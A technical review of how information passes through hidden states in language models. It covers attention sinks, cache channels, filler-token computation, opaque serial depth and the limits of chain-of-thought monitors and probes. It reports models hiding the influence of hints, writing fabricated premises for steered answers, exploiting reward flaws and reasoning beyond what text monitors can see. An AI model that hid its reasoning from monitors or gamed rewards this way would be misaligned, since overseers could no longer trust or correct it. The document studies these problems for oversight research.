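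Liu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 44% on a test of reasoning about images when told to think step by step, and 67% with SinkTrack. Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on the same test and got 63.0% without SinkTrack and 62.7% with it. The two baselines differ by almost as much as the gain that Liu and colleagues report, so that gain may come more from the experimental setup than from the start token.

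Zhu and colleagues' own method changes only the attention mask. While the model processes the prompt, they let the start token attend to every position at one layer. The start token's state becomes a mixture of the whole prompt, and its keys and values in later layers make that mixture available to every other token. The ordinary mask applies again when the model writes its answer. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a logic test from 42.2% to 46.3%.

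They also checked whether the start token now identified its prompt. For each of 500 inputs, they compared the start token's state with a summary of every input and chose the closest match. At the best layer, the match was correct 68% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% for guessing. If the 500 inputs are equally likely, 97% accuracy means the state holds at least 8.5 of the 9 bits needed to tell them apart. Without the change to the mask, the state was almost the same for every input.

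The drop in the start token's share of attention was a poor predictor of the improvement in score. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share fell by 52 percentage points, and the average score improved by 1.36 points over the best rival method. In Llama, the share fell by only 2 percentage points, but the score improved by 3.60 points.

Yoo and colleagues had also opened the mask for sinks, from the layer where the sinks first emerge to the second-to-last layer. The outputs of the sinks' heads barely changed, and accuracy rose by at most 0.25 points. The start token can evidently hold much more information in some setups than in others. The difference may depend on the layer at which information is added, since a small addition may have little effect on a state that has already become very large. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each model and task.

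These methods avoid the structural limit by removing the condition that the proof depends on, and this affects more than the start token. If the start token attends to a password at position 900, position 5 can attend to the start token in the next layer, so information travels backwards through the prompt. The causal mask no longer protects trusted instructions from a web page that comes after them. Sharing cached entries also becomes risky. A server can normally reuse a fixed start token's cache entry for every customer, but under Zhu and colleagues' method that entry contains information from one customer's prompt.

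### Models without sinks

Designers have other reasons to remove sinks, such as avoiding the huge activations that make models hard to compress. The most common method is to add a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output. This lets the head turn off its output instead of putting its attention on a sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues in which a gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. When all heads had to use the same gate value, the first token still received 30.1% of attention.

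*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates computed from the current hidden state eliminated sinks, while fixed gates and gates based only on a token's identity or position did not. The paper concludes that sinks were acting as a gate that depends on the input. Rizwan and colleagues' small gated models kept their sinks, but their gates were still mostly open after a short training run.

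Removing a constant sink doesn't remove a channel, as the formula for a head's output shows. If the sink's value is zero, the output is (1 − a)·c. With a gate g and no sink, it is g·c. Setting g = 1 − a gives the same output, so the gate can carry the same information as the attention share did. The start token stored nothing about the prompt, so removing it loses no stored information. The open model gpt-oss uses another substitute for the sink token, which *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes as a learnable sink score for each head. The score competes for attention but has no token or value behind it. The attention left for the real tokens still depends on how well they match the query.

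A gate may also leave the attention pattern in place. It multiplies the whole output, so it shrinks the sink's contribution from a·v to g·a·v without changing the attention share a. Attention scores alone therefore don't show how much a position contributes in a gated model. The gate also affects training, which uses gradients to adjust the model's weights. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), gradients from later positions that attend to the sink flow back through the sink's value, and a gate weakens them even if the attention weights stay the same.

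Some new designs may add places to store information. In Fesser and colleagues' vision transformers, gating eliminated the sinks that contributed nothing, but it increased the number that broadcast information. Adding a separate pathway for shared information reduced the number of broadcasting sinks, though that pathway is also a channel. The language model Kimi K3 combines gates with a different kind of attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Each of these layers keeps a running state of fixed size, which every token updates and later tokens read. Rizwan and colleagues estimate that these states take up about 0.2 gigabytes, assuming values for any dimensions the developers haven't published. The states can hold information from the whole text, and deleting one token's cache entry won't remove it.

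### A test for each position

For a particular model, an analyst can find out whether a sink or register stores a secret by testing the sink's value and its share of attention separately. The analyst needs two prompts of the same length, A and B, that differ only in the secret:

1. Compare the position's keys and values in the two runs at every layer. For a fixed start token they should match bit for bit. If they do, the position stores nothing about the difference between A and B.
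2. If they differ, rerun A with the position's value from B, keeping all of A's attention weights. A change in the output shows that the stored value can affect it.
3. Rerun A with its own value, but give the position the share of attention it had in B, and rescale the other weights so that they still add up to one. A change now shows that the attention share can affect the output.
4. Repeat this at every layer and for groups of positions, since several may hold copies of the same information.

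The position's key also needs testing, because a secret stored in the key can change how much attention later tokens give that position. Copying the key from B and recomputing the attention weights would reveal any such change.

The effects of the sink's value and its attention share can interact. Suppose the other tokens' average value is 5 in both runs. In run A, the sink has value 0 and receives 80% of the attention, so the head's output is 1. In run B, the sink has value 1 and receives 60%, so the output is 2.6. Changing the value first adds 0.8, and then changing the attention share adds another 0.8. Changing the attention share first adds 1.0, and then changing the value adds 0.6. The analyst should therefore report the results for both orders instead of a single percentage for each effect.

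Fesser and colleagues already change values and attention separately, but they take the replacement values from other sinks or ordinary tokens. Taking them from the same position in a run with a different secret would show whether the sink's effect depends on that secret. As with any patching experiment, a null result would apply only to the prompts tested.

The result determines which remedy could work. If the value carries the secret, blocking that position may help, provided no other position holds a copy. If only the attention share varies, blocking the sink can make the leak worse. In the first example, where the sink had a value of 0 and received 90% of the attention, removing it would raise the head's output from 0.5 to 5, letting through ten times as much of the other tokens' content.

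## How much passes through hidden states unseen in the text?

Many language models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person can read this text, but the hidden states at those positions may carry information that the words do not. Researchers can test for this in models that delete parts of their reasoning, because any information the model retains about a deleted passage must come from the remaining text or from the hidden states.

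### Summaries that hold more than their words

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and mementos 194. When a memento is complete, the software deletes its block from the KV cache to save memory. Later tokens can attend only to the question, the mementos and the current block.

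The model computes the memento's cache entries while it can still read the block, and those entries remain after the block is deleted. Later positions can then no longer read the block directly, but information from it can still reach them through the memento.

To find out whether the model relies on this connection, Kontonis and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It normally solved 66.1%. When the software instead discarded the cache after each memento and recomputed it from the question and the text of the mementos, accuracy fell to 50.8%, even though the words in each memento stayed the same. The first figure comes from 64 attempts at each problem and the second from only eight, but the sampling error for eight attempts is about three percentage points, much less than the drop.

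The cached entries evidently matter, but lost information may not explain the whole drop. The model was trained only on entries computed with the block in view, so the recomputed entries also differed from its training data. Training a second model on recomputed entries would separate these effects.

In another experiment, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a reasoning text, without changing the mementos' words. They then trained a probe to read the digits from the mementos' cache entries and tested it on passcodes that were not in its training data. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

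The probe predicted 65.2% of the digits correctly in Qwen3-8B and 71.2% in Qwen3-32B from the second memento, which could attend to the passcode. It predicted 26.7% and 23.0% correctly from the third, which could never attend to the passcode. The information in the third memento must have come through the second memento's entries, either directly or by way of the third block. The probe scored at chance on the first memento, which comes before the passcode. The causal mask guarantees this, so the result only checks the probe.

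The information was much easier to read in later layers. In Qwen3-8B, the probe got 10.8% of the third memento's digits right at the fourth layer and 26.5% at the last.

This channel is hidden from someone who sees only the mementos. But the deleted blocks are ordinary text, so anyone who saves the full transcript can read the passcode.

### From accuracy to bits

A random digit has ten equally likely values, which is 3.32 bits. The probe raises the chance of naming a digit of the deleted passcode from 10% to 26.7%, so the min-entropy leakage is at least

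**log₂(0.267 / 0.10) ≈ 1.4 bits per digit**

Shannon leakage also depends on how the probe's errors are distributed, which the accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Fano's inequality gives a lower limit that holds for any distribution. If e is the error rate, here 0.733, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability, then

**Shannon leakage ≥ log₂ 10 − h(e) − e·log₂ 9 ≈ 3.32 − 0.84 − 2.32 = 0.16 bits per digit**

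The last term accounts for the nine digits that could still be correct when the probe is wrong. For the second memento, the same calculations give at least 2.7 bits by min-entropy and 1.3 bits by Shannon's measure.

Because the digits are independent, their Shannon limits can be added. The third memento's entries hold at least 0.8 of the passcode's 16.6 bits, and the second's hold at least 6.4 bits. Qwen3-8B stores 144 kilobytes of cache per token, or more than a million bits, so storage space does not limit these figures.

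The passcode had nothing to do with the mathematics problem, so the probe shows only that the entries stored it. The recomputation test shows that the model used something in the entries, but doesn't identify what it used.

### Retrieval from a rolling cache

DeLise and Cromelin's tests provide evidence that the model uses information carried in its hidden states, because the model itself has to name a code after the code's cache entries are gone. In a model with L layers and an attention window of W positions, each layer can carry information forward by at most W − 1 positions, so information can travel at most L(W − 1) positions in total.

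Models vary widely in how much of this distance they can use. With the longer introduction to the code, Llama 3.1 8B still chose correctly 56% of the time when the code lay ten positions outside the window. Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer 30B scored well above that, while the Qwen models were near the 25% expected from guessing.

In a harder test, DeLise and Cromelin first told the models that the secret code would follow a certain marker, then inserted a stretch of filler before the marker and code. More filler after the code put it 32 to 256 positions outside the window of 512. When the first stretch of filler was shorter than the window, Muse Glimmer chose correctly in 95.4% of trials and Mistral in 54.2%. When it was at least as long as the window, they scored 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models were close to chance.

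The published designs of Mistral and Muse Glimmer both use sliding windows, so training with a limited window may teach a model to pass information forward. DeLise and Cromelin treat this as a hypothesis because the five models also differ in size and training data.

Kontonis and colleagues, by contrast, call their channel architectural rather than learned. They trained a four-layer transformer on synthetic sequences and found that the amount a probe could read from beyond a deleted block stayed about the same while the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%. The two findings are compatible because a path can carry information whether or not the model has learned to use it, and a probe can detect information that the model can't retrieve. So the Qwen models' failure to name the code doesn't prove that their caches had lost it.

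### Computation behind filler tokens

A model can also do hidden work when all of its text is visible. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between a question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. The models saw ten examples in the same format, then had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

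Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and report gains of up to 13 percentage points. The results for counting filler varied by model and task:

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
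| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable. The researchers could not stop the model from writing out its reasoning through its interface, and it did so in about 90% of its answers with counting filler. They discarded those answers, which probably left easier problems.

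The obvious explanation for the gains is that the model processes the question in the hidden states at the filler positions. A different filler, the word "pause" repeated, raised Claude Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points when it came after the question but by only 1.6 when it came before. This fits the explanation, because the causal mask prevents filler positions before the question from attending to it.

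However, the explanation fails in at least one case. With no examples in the prompt, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7%, even though the filler positions had no access to the question and so could not have helped compute the answer. The filler may instead have helped by changing the later tokens' positions, or by acting as an attention sink, where attention heads can put attention they don't need elsewhere.

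They also tested whether filler could help a model follow a second instruction without showing any working. Under the system instructions, the model had to answer "N/A" whenever the product of the two numbers was odd. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 did this for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without it, and was no less accurate on the other multiplications. Filler made no significant difference for two harder rules, which involved remainders after division by 3 and 7.

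This is a modest form of hidden reasoning because a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, so the model only has to check the last digit of each. Qwen3-235B went from never following the rule to following it 98.8% of the time, but its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%.

Attempts to train the effect into Qwen3-235B failed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the model better at multiplication, but afterwards it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference that was not statistically significant on 10,000 problems. Fine-tuning on filler written by Claude Opus 4.5 didn't help either, as one would expect, since the filler text contains no trace of any calculation Claude performed while writing it.

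Baherwani and colleagues also rewarded the model for reasoning about one question within text about another, but it learned to exploit flaws in the reward instead. These failures are mild evidence that training won't teach hidden reasoning by accident. However, they cover only one model and a few methods, and Claude Opus 4.5 benefits from filler even though the researchers did not train it to.

### Copying states out of a chain of thought

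If the hidden states behind written reasoning contain the solution to a problem, copying one of them into a run without reasoning should help the model solve it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using activation patching on 1,319 school mathematics problems. They ran each problem twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

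Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer, including nearly all of those the model had got wrong with written reasoning. The figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 99.7%.

One success per problem is an easy standard to meet, because Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every reasoning token at about half of the layers, which gave them nearly 3,000 attempts on a typical chain of 180 tokens. In Llama, 20% to 31% of individual patches worked on average, depending on the group of layers. When they replaced states that had worked with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer.

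A copied state can also work without containing the solution, because the model continues writing after the patch. The state might only prompt the model to reason in steps, which the direct-answer instruction had forbidden. The results give this some support. In Llama, states from verbs worked 42% of the time, compared with 13% for those from numbers used in a calculation. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked 34% of the time, and those from the last quarter 22%. If the states mainly carried partial results, the later ones should have worked more often.

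A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, suggests that a general prompt to reason isn't the full explanation. For each question in 25 tasks, they averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, higher than either model achieved with written reasoning. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement, so the gains depended on directions specific to each question.

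But sorting the states into those that had worked and those that had failed required the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that some hidden state would lead the model to the right answer, but not that the model could find that state on its own.

### How long a model can compute unseen

Filler and cached summaries give a transformer more hidden states to work with, but they barely lengthen the sequence of steps it can take without producing text. Every time information moves to a later position, it also moves up a layer. After the last layer, it has to pass through a token before the model can process it further.

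*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest path through the computation that passes through no human-readable step. A chain of thought can contain any number of steps in total, but the count restarts at each readable token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. Counting layers would be arbitrary because designers divide networks into layers in different ways. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the totals.

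Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. This takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
3. The output multiplies four values by weights and adds the results. This takes 3 steps.

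The method gives an upper bound of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 on the depth, since a more efficient arrangement of the same computation might need fewer steps. Formally, the depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on the circuit's size to exclude enormous lookup tables.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. These apply to the longest text each model accepts. For a text of T tokens, the bound for the largest model is

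**11,322 + 20·log₂ T**

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, so a hundred filler tokens make almost no difference to the limit.

Other designs allow much longer opaque paths. A recurrent network updates a running state at each token, so a path can run through the whole text as well as up through the layers. A latent-reasoning model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of picking a token, and repeats this for many steps.

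| Design | What the longest opaque path mainly grows with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Number of layers |
| Recurrent network | Layers plus tokens |
| Latent reasoning, if the thoughts are unreadable | Layers multiplied by hidden thoughts |
| Unreadable memory that the model can rewrite between requests | Total use of the memory, with no fixed limit |

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Its depth grows with the number of loops, so its designers can make it as shallow as an ordinary model or far deeper.

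### What counts as a readable step

The result of this calculation depends on which steps count as readable. That choice can change the result greatly, as it does for Google's DiffusionGemma. The model fills a block of text with random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it settles. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, an average of token vectors weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

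In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated two bounds on DiffusionGemma's depth. If nobody can read the information passed between revisions, the bound is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571 steps, 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B. The larger figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to roughly a third.

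To find out which figure is more appropriate, they restricted each vector to its eight most likely tokens, and performance on their benchmarks stayed the same. It also stayed the same when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Most of those tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near that position. This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need a private code to do well on these benchmarks.

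The vectors may not be fully readable, even when restricted. The restricted vectors contain the exact probabilities of the tokens they keep, and small differences between probabilities can carry information, as the scores in concept bottleneck models can. Engels and colleagues also warn that different training could make a similar model much more opaque.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule that an auditor could apply before training begins. The work comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

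- The model first learned to produce that kind of output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has added outputs without such a meaning, such as hidden vectors, mixtures of tokens or an invented vocabulary.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its own hidden states.

The second condition seems to exclude DiffusionGemma's weighted averages, which would favour the higher figure. The rule is otherwise lenient, since a chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that depends on the design, and they recommend testing separately whether people can understand the text.

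For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens, their estimate is roughly

**depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)**

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per state and 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running its layers twice would double this to 10,320. Letting it reason through 1,000 hidden thoughts would raise it to about 5.2 million. Among the open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000.

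The measure counts steps regardless of how much computation each does. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition, since it comes from long sequences of very small calculations. They take the increase in Kimi K3 more seriously because it comes from layers that keep a running state.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

The depth of closed models became a public issue in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Some safety experts feared this was a step towards opaque reasoning, as Kahn reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026).

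OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation graph of its frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Sheffield and colleagues). In another part of the reply, quoted in Reece's *Astra* (2026), he described chain-of-thought monitoring as fragile and getting worse, for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes".

If the statement refers to the longest opaque path, it rules out latent reasoning over thousands of hidden thoughts. It doesn't rule out looping, because a model half as deep as GPT-4 could run its layers four times and stay within the limit. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

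Pachocki didn't specify whether the figure covers one forward pass or the longest path between readable tokens. The two are the same for an ordinary transformer, but a model that passed hidden vectors from one token to the next could have a shallow forward pass and a very long opaque path. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of steps. The statement covers the models OpenAI had in early September 2026 and isn't a commitment about later ones.

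### Bits stored, bits used and steps taken

The experiments measure three quantities that can vary independently. Bits stored are the information an observer could extract from the hidden states, and probes give a lower bound on them. Bits used are the information that affects the output, which an analyst can test by changing or recomputing the states. Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on the length of the unseen computation, regardless of what information it handles.

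A model that copies a passcode from an old cache entry into its answer uses about 17 bits but needs only a few layers. A model that works through a long hidden plan and then answers yes or no reveals at most one bit, though the plan may take millions of steps. A company worried about confidential data should therefore care most about the bits used, or the bits stored if outsiders can see the cache. Depth matters more to someone worried that a model could plan without leaving a readable trace.

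The text determines an ordinary transformer's hidden states. These states can carry information missing from the current text only when the system deletes or shortens the text after computing them, or passes vectors forward without turning them into tokens.

Developers could measure how many bits the cache carries in such systems by using pairs of runs. They would put a different passcode in each run, in a passage that the system later deletes, keep the rest of the text identical, and swap the surviving cache entries between the runs. If the answers changed to match the other passcode, the entries would have carried it. Repeating this with many passcodes would give a lower limit on how many bits reach the output. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model because it requires access to the cache.

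Researchers could test how much of its available depth a model uses by giving it problems that require a known number of sequential steps and not letting it write anything down. The problems would need to have no known parallel shortcut, since a transformer can do many calculations at once. If accuracy collapsed after a few dozen steps in a model with a depth of thousands, the bound would greatly overstate the model's hidden reasoning. If adding loops let the model handle many more steps before accuracy collapsed, and adding filler did not, developers would have a strong reason to report how many loops each deployed model uses.

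## What does a monitor that finds nothing establish?

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest diagnoses and doesn't want a patient's insurer to affect them. The insurer's name appears in the patient's record, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second program, called a monitor, checks each response for signs that the insurer mattered. After 3,000 patients it has found none. There are three possible explanations:

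- **The information is absent.** Nothing the monitor reads depends on the insurer.
- **The information is present but unused.** The model's hidden states record the insurer, but the diagnosis would be the same with any other insurer.
- **This monitor can't read it.** The information is there, and may have changed some diagnoses, but the monitor failed to detect it.

A monitor is an observer in the sense of information-flow control, except that it works for the defender, so a limited view is now a weakness. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines what such a view can settle. Let π be one complete run of the model and view(π) the part that the monitor reads. An observation v settles a claim only if

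**the claim is true of every run π′ with view(π′) = v.**

If the model could have written the same reasoning whether or not the insurer influenced it, no monitor can determine from the text alone whether the insurer did. A monitor that also reads hidden states can in principle determine at least as much as one that reads only the text.

A real monitor may also miss something that could be worked out from what it sees. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) therefore compares an ideal monitor with one of limited ability. If X is the prompt, Z the written reasoning and O the output, the mutual information I(Z; O | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. If it is zero, reading the reasoning can't help any monitor predict the output, but even if it is positive, a particular monitor may still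 learn nothing from the reasoning.

### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers often test text monitoring by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion, and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that reasoning models don't always mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hint's answer over the right one. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed more than half of the cases.

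These rates also depend on the method used to judge what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged hints in 69.7% of cases according to a Claude Sonnet judge, and in 82.6% according to a method based partly on text patterns. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone, the two rates differed by 43 percentage points.

A hint can leave a trace in the reasoning even if the model never mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) compares reasoning written with and without a hint. In one example, the model with the hint reinterprets "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. A reader of both versions can see what the hint did, but a reader of only the hinted version sees a bad argument with no obvious cause. Dependence on a hint means that the model writes something different with the hint than without it, and a text monitor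 normally has only one of those runs to read.

Guan and colleagues built a broader set of tests of monitorability, which they define as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of these tests on 12 models, giving the monitor the reasoning but not the final answer. Intervention tests check whether the monitor can identify an outside influence, such as a hint. Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps a task needs, and outcome tests check whether it predicts a property of the response.

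For outcome tests, the score is the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of real cases that the monitor catches) and specificity (the share of other cases that it clears). A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of the others scores √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85. A monitor that clears everything scores zero because it catches no real cases.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, although it writes less. Monitorability scores like these describe a model's usual behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which rates how readable and complete the reasoning is, warns that its measures don't account for a model that behaves strategically.

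### Answers that the text has not yet revealed

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how far a text monitor can lag behind the model. They stopped at many points in the written reasoning and tried to predict the model's final choice among four options in three ways:

1. An attention probe combined the hidden states from all the positions so far, giving more weight to some than to others.
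2. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
3. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the answer it indicated. It could reply "N/A", which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

On MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, the first two methods were accurate from the start and the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster, on average, the probe's accuracy rose than the monitor's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a substantial gap can remain on harder questions.

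In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last. In one of these responses, the model wrote that it needed to "recall" a term from history and went through the four options three times, while the probe's prediction never changed. A monitor that reported "no answer yet" would have described the text correctly but missed the answer that the probe could already decode from the model.

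### When a task requires written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why text monitoring should work better on hard tasks. A transformer can do only a limited number of consecutive steps without passing the results through written text (its opaque serial depth), so it has to use the text as working memory for longer reasoning. Models learn to write from human language, so people can usually understand that text. A clean report from a monitor is therefore better evidence against a long, complicated plan than against a quick decision.

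Korbak and colleagues note that the argument guarantees only that some reasoning appears in the text, which might not include the harmful part. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and experiments with filler tokens show that models can already do some useful work without showing it in the text. Further training could make the text harder to understand, and future models might deliberately disguise their reasoning.

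Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the argument on diagnosis and other hard classification tasks. They removed one attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the prompt and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. If p₁ is its success rate with the attribute and p₀ its rate without it, the attribute must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

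**R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁**

With rates of 60% and 45%, R is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. If the reasoning relies openly on the attribute in only 5% of correct answers, the monitorability score is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

They then kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without written reasoning. In Qwen3-8B's diagnoses of thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its written reasoning.

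Bürger and colleagues tested whether the attributes acted only after the reasoning was complete. They took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute, held its hidden states fixed, and added the attribute just before the answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, which the attributes changed without appearing in it as reasons.

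This is consistent with the argument about long plans. The diagnosis needed written steps, but taking the patient's sex into account apparently didn't need steps of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the monitored property itself requires enough consecutive steps, though they haven't tested this. An insurer's influence on a diagnosis would probably resemble that of the patient's sex, so the hospital's case is a hard one for a text monitor. The experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score by claiming to rely on every attribute.

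### What probes can and can't establish

The hospital could train a probe to detect the insurer in the hidden states. The probe would almost certainly succeed at the position of the insurer's name, but this would not show whether the insurer affects the diagnosis, because later layers may not use what the probe reads.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) showed that a probe could predict a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. The probe was a direction in the hidden states, found by subtracting the average state for one answer from the average for another. Pushing the hidden states along this direction changed the model's answer, which is evidence that the model responds to what the probe reads. When the push led to a wrong answer, the written reasoning sometimes contained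 fabricated premises that supported it, so a text monitor would have read a justification that didn't cause the answer.

When a probe fails to find information in a model, that is weak evidence that the information is absent. Boppana and colleagues also tried linear probes that read one token at a time, and these scored near chance. The attention probes succeeded on the same models because they could combine information from many positions.

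Probes can also go out of date. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued training several models and found that probes fitted to the earlier versions fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there, since a linear adjustment between the old and new hidden states restored the probes in all nine cases tested. If the hospital's supplier updated the model and nobody refitted the probe, the probe's reports could become clean for that reason alone.

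The detector may also test for the wrong kind of signal. *Your Model Is Leaking* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detectors tested mostly missed information deliberately placed in activations.

### Natural language autoencoders

A probe answers only the question its designer thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that describes a hidden state in ordinary English without being given a question. It uses two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The verbaliser turns a hidden state into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor recover the original state. The main score is the fraction of variance explained:

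**FVE = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the hidden states)**

An autoencoder's reconstruction score is 0 if it always guesses the average state and 1 if it reconstructs every state perfectly. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation, which could include a secret. A high score also doesn't mean each sentence the autoencoder writes is true, because training never checks the sentences against the facts.

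Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the explanations in other ways. They tested whether the explanations revealed facts that the hidden state should contain, and compared claims about the prompt with the prompt itself. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, one explanation of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. A claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true.

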